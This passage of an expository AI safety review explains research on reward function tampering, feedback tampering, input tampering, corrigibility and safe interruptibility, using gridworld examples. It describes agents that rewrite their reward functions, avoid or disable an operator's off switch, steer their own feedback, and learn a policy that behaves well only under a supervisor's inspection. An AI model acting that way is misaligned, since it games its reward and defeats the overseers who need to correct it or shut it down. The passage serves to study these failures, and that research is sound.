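4. **All of this continues to hold as capability grows.** In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from 2016, Jessica Taylor asked for systems that keep getting better at producing sandwiches "without ever reaching a tipping point" where they have an incentive to do something else.

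## Scoring the future with the current reward function

When the warehouse robot edits its price list to raise its next reward, it tampers with its reward function through the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2. Everitt and Hutter argue in their Claim 1 that a standard reinforcement learning agent, one that maximises observed reward, may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function.

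A designer could try to protect the reward function by encrypting it or isolating it from the agent. Everitt and Hutter doubt that such defences would hold against a sufficiently capable agent. They instead change what the agent maximises, so that it gains nothing by getting past the defences.

### One changed subscript

Let k be the present step and m the last step of the episode. A standard agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

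R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m).

It scores each future state with the function that will be in force when that state arrives. In current-reward-function optimization, the agent maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k),

so it scores every future state with the function it has now.

Suppose the robot has time for three deliveries, or for two if it first rewrites the list to give 100 points per parcel instead of one. Each parcel counts once, on delivery. The standard agent compares 2 × 100 = 200 with 3 × 1 = 3 and rewrites the list. The other agent may predict just as accurately that the new list would give 200 points, but it values those two deliveries at one point each, using the current list. It compares 2 with 3 and goes to fetch a parcel.

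In the diagram, the arrow into R_2 now starts at Θ_1, so the path through the edited list is gone. The robot would still score higher if Θ_1 were more generous. But Θ_1 is set before the robot first acts, and no directed path leads from the robot's actions to it, as Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain in their blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*.

The agent needs what the post calls query access, which is the ability to look up the reward the current function would give a state that the agent has only predicted. An ordinary learner receives one number per step and learns which actions lead to larger numbers. If it learns enough to predict the effect of editing the list, it will find that editing leads to larger numbers too. Query access is easiest to use in a model-based agent, which predicts the results of a plan before choosing it and can pass the predicted states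 to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues expected most model-based algorithms to be fairly easy to convert, but thought model-free algorithms, which learn the value of actions without predicting states, might be harder.

### Planning when the function may change

The agent applies this rule at every step. It optimises Θ_1 at step 1 and Θ_2 at step 2, so a change in the reward function can make the agent undo its own work. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that spends several steps moving rocks to a goal area and then, when its reward function starts to reward diamonds, clears the rocks out to make room. This is time-inconsistency, and an agent can plan for it or ignore it.

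Everitt and Hutter call an agent that plans for it *TI-considering*. Such an agent predicts that each later action will serve whatever function is in force at the time. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. For the last decision, find the best action for every possible state and every possible setting of the reward function, scoring the outcome with that setting.
2. Go back one step. For every state, setting and action, predict what follows, including any change in the setting, on the assumption that the later choices will be the ones already found. Score the predicted states with the setting at this earlier step, and record the best action.
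3. Continue back to the present step, and take the action recorded for the actual state and setting.

In symbols, with π* for the later choices,

Q*(s_k, θ_k, a_k) = E[ R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k) | s_k, θ_k, a_k, π*_{k+1:m} ].

The scores all use θ_k, but the choices in π* depend on later settings. A path through the reward function therefore remains:

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

This path runs through one of the agent's later decisions. Such a path gives the agent a reason only to gather information if the later decision serves the same objective. Here A_2 serves Θ_2, so Everitt and Hutter draw it as the decision of a different agent, and the rule does not apply. The robot at step 1 gains if the robot at step 2 pursues step 1's goal, and it can bring this about by leaving the reward function unchanged. Claim 2 is that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering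 agent may have for its implemented reward function is to preserve it. Small changes can be harmless. For example, doubling every reward would not change which actions are best.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions. Its procedure is shorter:

1. For each possible policy, predict the states it would lead to.
2. Add up the rewards that the present function gives those states.
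3. Take the first action of the policy with the highest total, and start again at the next step with whatever function is then in force.

This agent never predicts future settings of its reward function, so changing them can't make any plan look better or worse to it. Under two of the three assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its implemented reward function (Claim 3). The agent may be quite wrong about its own future, because a change to the reward function could interrupt the actions it has planned.

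### Three assumptions

Each assumption corresponds to arrows that Everitt and Hutter leave out of the diagram.

Both claims require the function to be *private*, meaning that its settings don't directly affect the state of the world. The function isn't private if others can inspect it and respond. An agent might then rewrite its function to convince a partner that it is inclined to cooperate. If the partner treats the agent better as a result, that changes the future state and can raise the score even under the old function.

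Both claims also require the function to be *state-based*, meaning that the reward it assigns to a future step depends only on the state at that step, not on the reward function in force by then. Everitt and Hutter don't give an example of a function that violates this, but suppose the current function adds a bonus at every step where the function then in force gives the maximum reward. The agent could score the future with its current function, as the design requires, and still gain by installing a new function that gives every state the maximum reward.

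Claim 2 also requires the reward function to be *uninformative*, meaning that the agent can't use it to learn how the world will change. If the user's reaction to an altered function would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may alter the function to see the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this motive if it assumes that its later selves won't observe the later functions.

Everitt and Hutter accept that in many settings these assumptions will not fully hold. They think writing them down still helps, because a designer can then judge how badly a particular system breaks them.

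### Rocks and diamonds

To compare the agents, Everitt and Hutter use a gridworld, a board of tiles on which an agent walks around and pushes objects. The version in their 2021 text has one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can get underneath each rock and push it straight up into the goal area. The observed reward at each step is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

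The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the implemented function starts with them reversed. Each setting has its own tile and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on that tile. The user occupies another tile, and if the agent walks over the user, both settings take their intended values. The agent starts directly above the user with a wall on its right, so it must either walk over the user or detour to the left.

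The first table compares three plans at the start of the episode. It shows the reward per step that each agent predicts once the objects are in place.

| Plan | What the agent would really do next | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make both settings +1 | Place all three objects | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 2 |
| Avoid the user and keep the settings | Place two rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
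| Walk over the user and keep the correction | Place the diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The TI-ignoring agent predicts 2 in every row because it assumes it will place two rocks whatever happens to the settings. It therefore takes the shortest route to the rocks, which leads over the user. The user corrects the reward function, and the agent optimises for diamonds from the next step on.

Everitt and Hutter describe where each agent ends up, and the formula gives the rewards:

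| Agent | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One diamond, two rocks | 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| TI-considering | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | One diamond | 1 | 1 |

Both tables assume that all three objects fit in the goal area, which is two tiles wide in the drawing. If only two fit, the standard agent could get the maximum of 2 by placing both rocks there under the original settings, so it would have no need to edit the settings. The other two agents would behave the same either way.

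The agent that preserves its reward function earns less of the intended reward than the one that rewrites it. It also avoids the user, which violates one of Everitt and Hutter's conditions for the proper operation of the reward function. The TI-ignoring agent does what the designers wanted, but partly because of the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, this agent would have no reason to go there and would deliver rocks. If one of the settings tiles lay on its shortest route, it would step on the tile and change its reward function, even with no incentive to do so.

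The blog post uses a different board, with a mechanism borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The agent can push the words that determine what earns reward. The reward function correctly rewards diamonds at first, but there are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent can get the most reward by pushing the reward word and collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues trained a standard agent on this board, and it quickly learned to do this. An agent using current-reward-function optimization left the word alone. It received less reward but collected diamonds much better.

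They built that second agent without a predictive model. It learned one value function for the number of diamonds in the goal area and another for the number of rocks, and the current reward description determined which one it maximised. If it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to rocks. The experiment shows that the design can work in a trained system, but the board was small and the initial reward function was right, so it doesn't test what happens when the agent starts with a wrong one.

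### From self-modification to interruption

Everitt and Hutter suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward function tampering, and they credit him with the solution. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, and it makes a rewrite only if the searcher finds a proof that doing so now would yield more utility than leaving the code as it is. It therefore uses its present utility function to evaluate any proposal to replace that function. However, Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A program with that goal would not swap it for an easier one, but it could still gain by tampering with whatever supplies the inputs.

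Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable systems in general will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. Bill Hibbard gave a formal version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He proved that an agent would not modify itself if it made only modifications that strictly increased its expected utility.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed the requirement of a strict increase. Their paper grew out of one of the MIRIx workshops, a series supported by MIRI. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action and its next utility function. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's ability to modify itself, because if an agent with complete freedom makes no harmful changes, limited ability poses no extra danger.

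Their example is a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Function used to score the future | Later actions it expects | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have later | Can be either kind | Seeks it |
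| Ignorant | The present one | Those of its present policy | Indifferent, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | Those of its future policy | Avoids harmful changes, resists correction |

Each step's utility lies between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the hedonistic agent values the command at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the most any plan can be worth. The realistic agent predicts that the command would leave its future self with no reason to play good chess. It scores that future with its present function, which rewards winning, so it leaves the bug alone.

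Everitt and colleagues proved that this result holds for every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties, in the situations its own choices lead to. The agent doesn't need a penalty for self-modification, so it can still make useful changes such as speeding up its code. But they note that the theorem doesn't rule out the agent modifying the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

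The realistic agent is an earlier form of the TI-considering agent. The ignorant agent has the same structure as the TI-ignoring agent, and in 2016 Everitt and colleagues classed it as faulty because it could damage itself without foreseeing the result. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, found a use for this kind of ignorance. MIRI announced the paper in *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that accept correction.

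"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out. In a smaller example, one action gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a state where an operator can interrupt the agent. Another gives 0.9 and keeps the agent away from that state. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account will avoid the operator.

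Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa needs a small change to have it. Both algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes. If an operator forces a poor action, Sarsa's estimate for the preceding action falls, but Q-learning's does not. Everitt and Hutter's TI-ignoring agent applies the same idea to changes in the reward function.

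### What standard algorithms do

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested how several algorithms respond when the action carried out differs from the one the policy selects. They showed that an on-policy algorithm can ignore such changes, contrary to an earlier hypothesis that on-policy algorithms adapt to them and off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore them. Q-learning is off-policy and fits the hypothesis. Sarsa is on-policy, but it has two natural extensions to this setting. Empirical Sarsa updates its estimates using the action that was carried out. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy and, though still on-policy, behaves like Q-learning.

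In one of their experiments, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The last column below follows from these rules.

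| Algorithm | Choice | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

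Evolution strategies, which search for policies with high total reward however that reward arises, found a policy that behaves well only under inspection. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

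Two further gridworlds show the disadvantage of ignoring interventions. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that a supervisor might use to stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. For an algorithm to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky, the designer must decide which interventions count as modified actions and which count as part of the environment.

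Everitt and Hutter see the same trade-off for reward functions. A TI-considering agent is preferable if protecting the function from accidents matters more than the user's ability to change it, and a TI-ignoring agent is preferable otherwise. They infer from the work on interruptions and modified actions that some variants of Sarsa may naturally be TI-considering and Q-learning TI-ignoring.

This is an analogy, since Langlois and Everitt modified actions, not reward functions. It doesn't mean that ordinary Q-learning is safe from reward function tampering. A Q-learning robot that receives its points from the price list would learn that editing the list earns more points. To avoid this, it would have to learn from rewards computed with the current list, as the agent in the blog post did with its separate values for rocks and diamonds.

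### Keeping the wrong function

The obvious objection to current-reward-function optimization is that the current function may be wrong. A TI-considering agent will then protect the mistake, as it does in the rocks-and-diamonds example. Everitt and colleagues raised this objection in the 2016 self-modification paper, writing that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". They warned that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct its utility function. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned more, the agent would have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learned.

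Everitt and Hutter use the TI-ignoring agent to address the problem of resistance. In their 2019 text, they call a system weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent the user from updating its objective, and the TI-ignoring agent meets this standard. A strongly corrigible agent must also have an incentive to keep the user able to make corrections, for instance by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to.

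The TI-ignoring agent has neither of these incentives. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, such an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. It starts the process even if the user is going to change the reward function so that diamonds no longer count, because its current function rewards diamonds. The agent doesn't resist correction, but the user has to notice the mistake first, and by then it may be too late to undo the damage. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. An agent that anticipates corrections has to treat them as evidence about what the user wants, which introduces the risk of feedback tampering.

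Current-reward-function optimization mainly helps meet the fourth of the demands drawn from MIRI's work, that a solution should keep working as the system becomes more capable. As long as its assumptions hold, a more capable agent that discovers how to edit its reward function still gains nothing by replacing it with a more generous one. But this covers only one kind of tampering, and the other three demands remain unmet. If the current function scores camera images, it will give the highest score to a future in which the camera shows a picture of a sandwich. If training has produced a function that rewards "whatever makes the person press the button", the agent will optimize that. The formula R(S_t; Θ_k) also requires a description of the world that distinguishes a real sandwich from a perfect simulation of one.

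## Learning the goal from feedback the agent can influence

An agent that optimizes its current reward function depends on people to notice when that function is wrong. Designers rarely get a reward function right by hand, so they often train it from human feedback and keep updating it while the agent works. In the warehouse, a supervisor might rate the robot's deliveries, and a program would adjust the price list to fit the ratings. This lets people correct mistakes, but it also opens a further path in the diagram, with D_2 for the feedback:

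A_1 → D_2 → Θ_2 → R_2

Suppose the morning supervisor checks parcels for damage and the evening supervisor only counts them. A robot that arranges to be rated in the evening will learn a reward function that ignores damage and is easier to score well on. This is called feedback tampering. One of Everitt and Hutter's examples is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and finds that it can write its own.

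The TI-ignoring agent plans as if its reward function will never change, so it has no incentive to do any of this, but it also has no incentive to ask anyone questions. An agent meant to learn its goal has to value feedback without preferring one answer to another.

### The expert and the fool

Everitt and Hutter's 2019 text gives a small numerical example. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. The agent starts beside an expert, who always tells the truth and in this case says "diamond". The agent then takes two actions. It can collect a rock, which always succeeds, or try for a diamond, which succeeds 25% of the time. It can also ask the expert again, or ask a fool, who says "rock" whatever the user wants. The agent earns 1 each time it collects the item named in the latest feedback, and 0 otherwise.

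If the agent tries for a diamond twice, its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it asks the fool and then collects a rock, it gets 0 + 1 = 1. A standard agent therefore asks the fool, although the expert has already told it the truth. The gap widens in longer episodes, and with ten actions the diamond plan is worth 2.5 and the fool plan 9.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it, and asked when this is really learning. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, with success worth 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

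If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable* and compare this to an incentive for feedback tampering. A process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the reward function that the agent expects to learn on average.

They also define a stronger property. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines the right reward function and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about the environment. With μ for a possible environment and h for a complete history of actions and observations,

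P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The agent's actions affect P(μ | h) by changing what evidence it collects, but they can't affect P(R | μ), the probability that R is the right reward function in environment μ. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents are sure to agree, because either parent then reveals the same fact.

If the parents answer independently, and each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable because asking either parent gives even odds of each career. But the child can still influence it. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of whichever career the parent it asks names, so the facts of that world alone don't determine the career.

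Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why the difference matters. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns the reward if its side loses. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of ending up with the function that rewards a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because it's much easier to lose on purpose than to win.

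### Direct learning

Everitt and Hutter give two designs that are uninfluenceable in this sense. In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ_*), and treats Θ_* as a hidden variable. The designers supply a prior, P(Θ_*), over what the user might want, and a likelihood, P(D_t | S_t, Θ_*), which gives the probability of each piece of feedback in each state if the user wants Θ_*. The agent evaluates a policy much as Dewey's value learner would. It predicts the states and feedback that the policy would lead to, updates the prior on that feedback by Bayes' rule, and scores the states under every candidate for Θ_*, weighting each candidate by its updated probability.

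Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, has the same structure. A person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it, and the machine infers it from what the person does.

In the example, the fool says "rock" whether the user wants rocks or diamonds. That answer has a probability of 1 in both cases, so hearing it doesn't change the agent's certainty that the user wants diamonds. The agent values the fool plan at 0 and the diamond plan at 0.5.

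In the diagram, the reward now depends on the state and on Θ_*, which the agent can't affect. Feedback reaches the reward only by way of the agent's later decisions, as in

D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

The agent has the same objective at every step, so A_2 counts as the agent's own decision, and its only reason to influence the feedback is to gain information. Everitt and Hutter conclude in Claim 4 that a direct learning agent can have only one instrumental goal for its implemented reward function, which is to make that function more informative about the intended one.

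The claim needs adapted versions of the three assumptions behind current-reward-function optimization. The implemented function must again be private and give no information about how the world works. The third assumption is now that the intended reward depends only on the state. Otherwise, a path would run directly from the implemented function to the reward.

The remaining incentive is partly desirable. An agent that wants more information about Θ_* has two motives that the TI-ignoring agent lacked. It has reason to keep the user able to give feedback, and because it expects to learn more, it may avoid starting an irreversible process.

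But Claim 4 does not limit how the agent gets its information. It might question the user endlessly or read private messages. Taylor and colleagues raised an extreme case: a system designed to do what a trusted person would have done might operate on that person's brain to find out more exactly what they would have done. The designers would have to rule out such methods in some other way, for instance by making the user's objections part of the intended reward.

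### The counterfactual reward function

Everitt and Hutter's second design uses the reward function that training would have produced if the agent had behaved differently. The designers first fix a safe policy, π_safe, perhaps by training an agent to modest competence in a sealed-off simulation. The agent then evaluates any other policy in these steps:

1. Predict the states and feedback that the policy would lead to.
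2. Use all of this, together with past experience, to infer what feedback people would have given if the agent had followed π_safe from the start.
3. Feed the hypothetical feedback to a simple learning program, which turns it into a reward function.
4. Score the states from step 1 with that reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to maximise whatever reward function a note in an envelope describes an hour from now. The agent can write that note itself. If it instead has to maximise the reward function the note would have described had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write its own note, but it learns nothing about that reward function by doing so.

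Claim 5 gives the same result as Claim 4. Real feedback affects the reward only through the agent's decisions, so the agent can gain by making the feedback more informative and in no other way. The appendix to the 2019 text compares four agents on the two plans:

| Agent | Feedback that determines the score | Try for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then collect a rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The latest | 0.5 | 1 |
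| TI-ignoring | What it has at the start | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direct learning | All of it, weighed by the likelihood | 0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | What π_safe would have received | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row holds only if π_safe doesn't visit the fool. If π_safe went to the fool first, the hypothetical feedback would be "rock", and the agent would collect rocks from its first action.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual design on a gridworld version of the career example. Money lies one step from the start, and a stethoscope lies one step in the opposite direction. The father is closer than the mother, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard learner splits its goal evenly between the two careers until it hears an answer, then adopts the first one it hears. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say, because its safe policy is to walk straight to her.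 The researchers treated this as the correct goal and trained each agent 1,000 times.

| Parents' answers | What the standard learner does | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Always "doctor" from both | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
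| Independent, even odds | Asks the father | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard learner makes a detour to hear an answer it could already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. It loses 0.4 by doing so under either reward function. In the second row, it could predict the answer just as well but avoids hearing it, since an evenly split goal lets it count half the value of the money. The counterfactual agent can act on what it knows the mother would say, so it has no reason to seek or avoid her answer. These agents had only 36 states to learn about, and the experimenters supplied the counterfactual answers, so the results illustrate the theory more than they test whether a large system could infer such answers itself.

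### Judging the feedback

Direct learning avoids the fool because the designers told the agent, through the likelihood, that the fool's answers are uninformative. Everitt and Hutter point out that if the designers had given the fool the same credibility as the expert, the agent might ask both and average the answers. If the agent believes that each adviser is right 90% of the time, and one says "diamond" while the other says "rock", it is back to even odds. A rock is then worth 0.5 to it, and an attempt at a diamond only 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The agent therefore collects rocks, even though it has no incentive to tamper, and there is no sign that something has gone wrong.

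Designers can easily write a likelihood for two advisers in a gridworld. For a real system, they would have to specify how probable each human reaction is in every state, including states where the agent has misled, frightened or flattered the person reacting. With the counterfactual design, they have somewhat less to specify, because a safe policy would have produced the hypothetical feedback and the learning program doesn't have to correct it for manipulation. But the agent still needs a good model of people to work out what that feedback would have been.

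A bad likelihood also makes the agent harder to correct. A direct learning agent treats a user's correction as more evidence, so if it has become too confident in the wrong goal, it can misjudge the correction and carry on. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent may even have an incentive to resist correction. They suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process, just as a TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward function. The user can then switch off the learning if it goes wrong, leaving the agent with its current reward function.

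This repair removes some of the design's appeal. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and Hutter's combination keeps the process open to change. It relies on the agent not taking such changes into account, which removes the agent's motive for causing them.

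Both designs also require a lot of computation. If the reward function has only ten yes-or-no settings, there are 1,024 candidates for Θ_*, and a direct learning agent has to weigh them all against every course of events it predicts. Everitt and Hutter expect counterfactual reasoning to take about as much computation as full Bayesian reasoning. They consider both designs harder to specify and optimise than designs that use the current reward function.

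Neither claim covers cases where the agent influences its feedback without gaining from doing so. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of a model's answers are used to train its reward function. If a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, people who choose those answers train the reward function to give higher scores for promoting the brand. Further training then makes the model promote the brand more. This can happen even if the model is unaware that it is in training and has no motive to maximise reward, so removing the incentive to tamper would not remove the problem.

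### Corrupted rewards and decoupled feedback

The likelihood matters more because an agent can't, in general, learn from experience which feedback to trust. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the observed reward, like the delusion function in Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it always observes a reward of 1 there.

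The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead, and the corruption function converts this back to r, then distorts it as in the original world. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. It can't tell, for example, whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds must add up to 100, so if it earns 90 in one, it earns 10 in the other.

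Everitt and colleagues state the result in terms of regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for that world. If every form of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

They then made the problem easier by letting the designers guarantee that some states are free of corruption and by limiting how many of the others are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. Even so, they constructed cases in which a standard agent's average regret approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states without a guarantee. With 100 such states, the agent loses up to 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward does just as badly. Both agents learn about a state's reward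 only by being in that state, so when they observe a high reward in a corrupt state, they can't check it from any other state.

Decoupled feedback removes this limitation by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. In state s, the agent receives the identity of some other state s′ and a report of that state's reward. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good.

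Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the reports that the agent receives there. In both states, the agent hears that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The agent can be sure this is true, because both states would have to be corrupt for it to be false. A standard agent hears only each state's report on itself, which is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1.

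More generally, let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state guaranteed not to be corrupt or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q states, correct reports outnumber false ones, so the agent can go by the majority. In both cases, its average regret falls to zero over time.

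They judged that learning from stories and careful human evaluation in the laboratory could both meet this condition. A story, for instance, can describe any state from anywhere. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning often doesn't meet it, because a person's actions mainly reveal the value of nearby states. In one of their examples, the person prefers the first of two states, but in the second state the agent always misreads the person's action as a wish to stay. The person's actions in the first state don't show which state is better. If the agent considers misreading less likely than accurate perception, it stays in the second state permanently. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues later trained agents with decoupled feedback.

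Where richer feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest the agent pick at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. This is a form of quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor's work at MIRI. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the easier conditions above hold, the average regret is at most about 0.06.

The majority rule works because the corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. It fails when the people giving feedback share a mistake. If everyone in the house wrongly believes that the shower is good for the robot, the robot will get the same wrong report in every room. The same happens if a replica sandwich fools every observer.

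Direct learning bears most on the second of the four demands drawn from MIRI's work, that the agent learn the right goal from ambiguous labels. The agent can treat a button press as evidence about sandwiches, and with a good likelihood it would give the press little weight when there may be a replica on the table. However, that likelihood is the value-learning model that Taylor and colleagues said a programmer must specify, and the programmer still has to supply the other two items they listed, the type of the world-state and the prior over utility functions. Armstrong and colleagues add that if learning consists of "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can use, which is the third demand. Direct learning only partly meets the fourth demand, that the solution hold as capability grows. A more capable agent gains no new motive to steer its feedback,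 but it will find more ways to affect people, and the designers' likelihood has to be right about all of them.

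## Rewarding the agent's beliefs instead of its observations

In the 2016 sandwich case, a system can hold a printed picture of a sandwich in front of its camera without touching the reward function or influencing anyone's feedback. This is input tampering, and scoring the future with the current reward function doesn't prevent it. Let S_2 be the state of the room after the system's first action, O_2 the camera image, and Θ^O_2 the relation between the room and the image. Two routes lead from the action to the reward:

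A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2

On the upper path, the system makes a sandwich and the camera shows it. On the lower, unwanted path, the system changes what the camera shows for a given room. Everitt and Hutter conclude in Claim 6 that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs.

Reward function tampering was easier to remove from the diagram because the wanted path didn't pass through the edited price list. Here, both the wanted and unwanted paths reach the reward through the camera image. Deleting the arrow from O_2 to R_2 would remove both, so the reward needs another source of information about the room.

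In their 2019 text, Everitt and Hutter considered repeating the earlier trick by scoring future rooms as the present, uncovered camera would show them, but they thought this much harder. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, so designers can run it on any image they like, but they have no program that takes the state of the world as input and returns the image the camera would show.

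### What counts as tampering with a sensor

Their model is a partially observed process with one addition. The observation is

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t),

where O is a fixed template and Θ^O_t holds its settings at time t, which the agent's actions can change. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter had used a delusion function that distorted the reward after an evaluator had worked it out. Θ^O distorts the information before the reward function receives it.

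The agent tampers if it moves Θ^O_t outside the range the designers intended. The designers have to allow some range because ordinary behaviour also changes what a camera shows. For example, a robot that turns its head may no longer see the table, but it hasn't tampered with its camera.

Whether the system's behavior counts as tampering depends on what S_t stands for. If S_t were the complete physical state, it would include the printed picture in front of the lens. The camera would still record whatever light reaches it, so the relation between the complete state and the image would be unchanged, and by this definition the system would not have tampered with anything.

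Everitt and Hutter therefore define tampering by the relation between the observation and the *task-relevant features* of the state, such as whether there is a sandwich on the table. They suggest, somewhat loosely, testing this relation by asking how the input would change if somebody changed the feature. Taking the sandwich away changes the image if the lens is clear, but not if the picture is in front of it. Although the picture is a physical object in the room, the model includes it in Θ^O.

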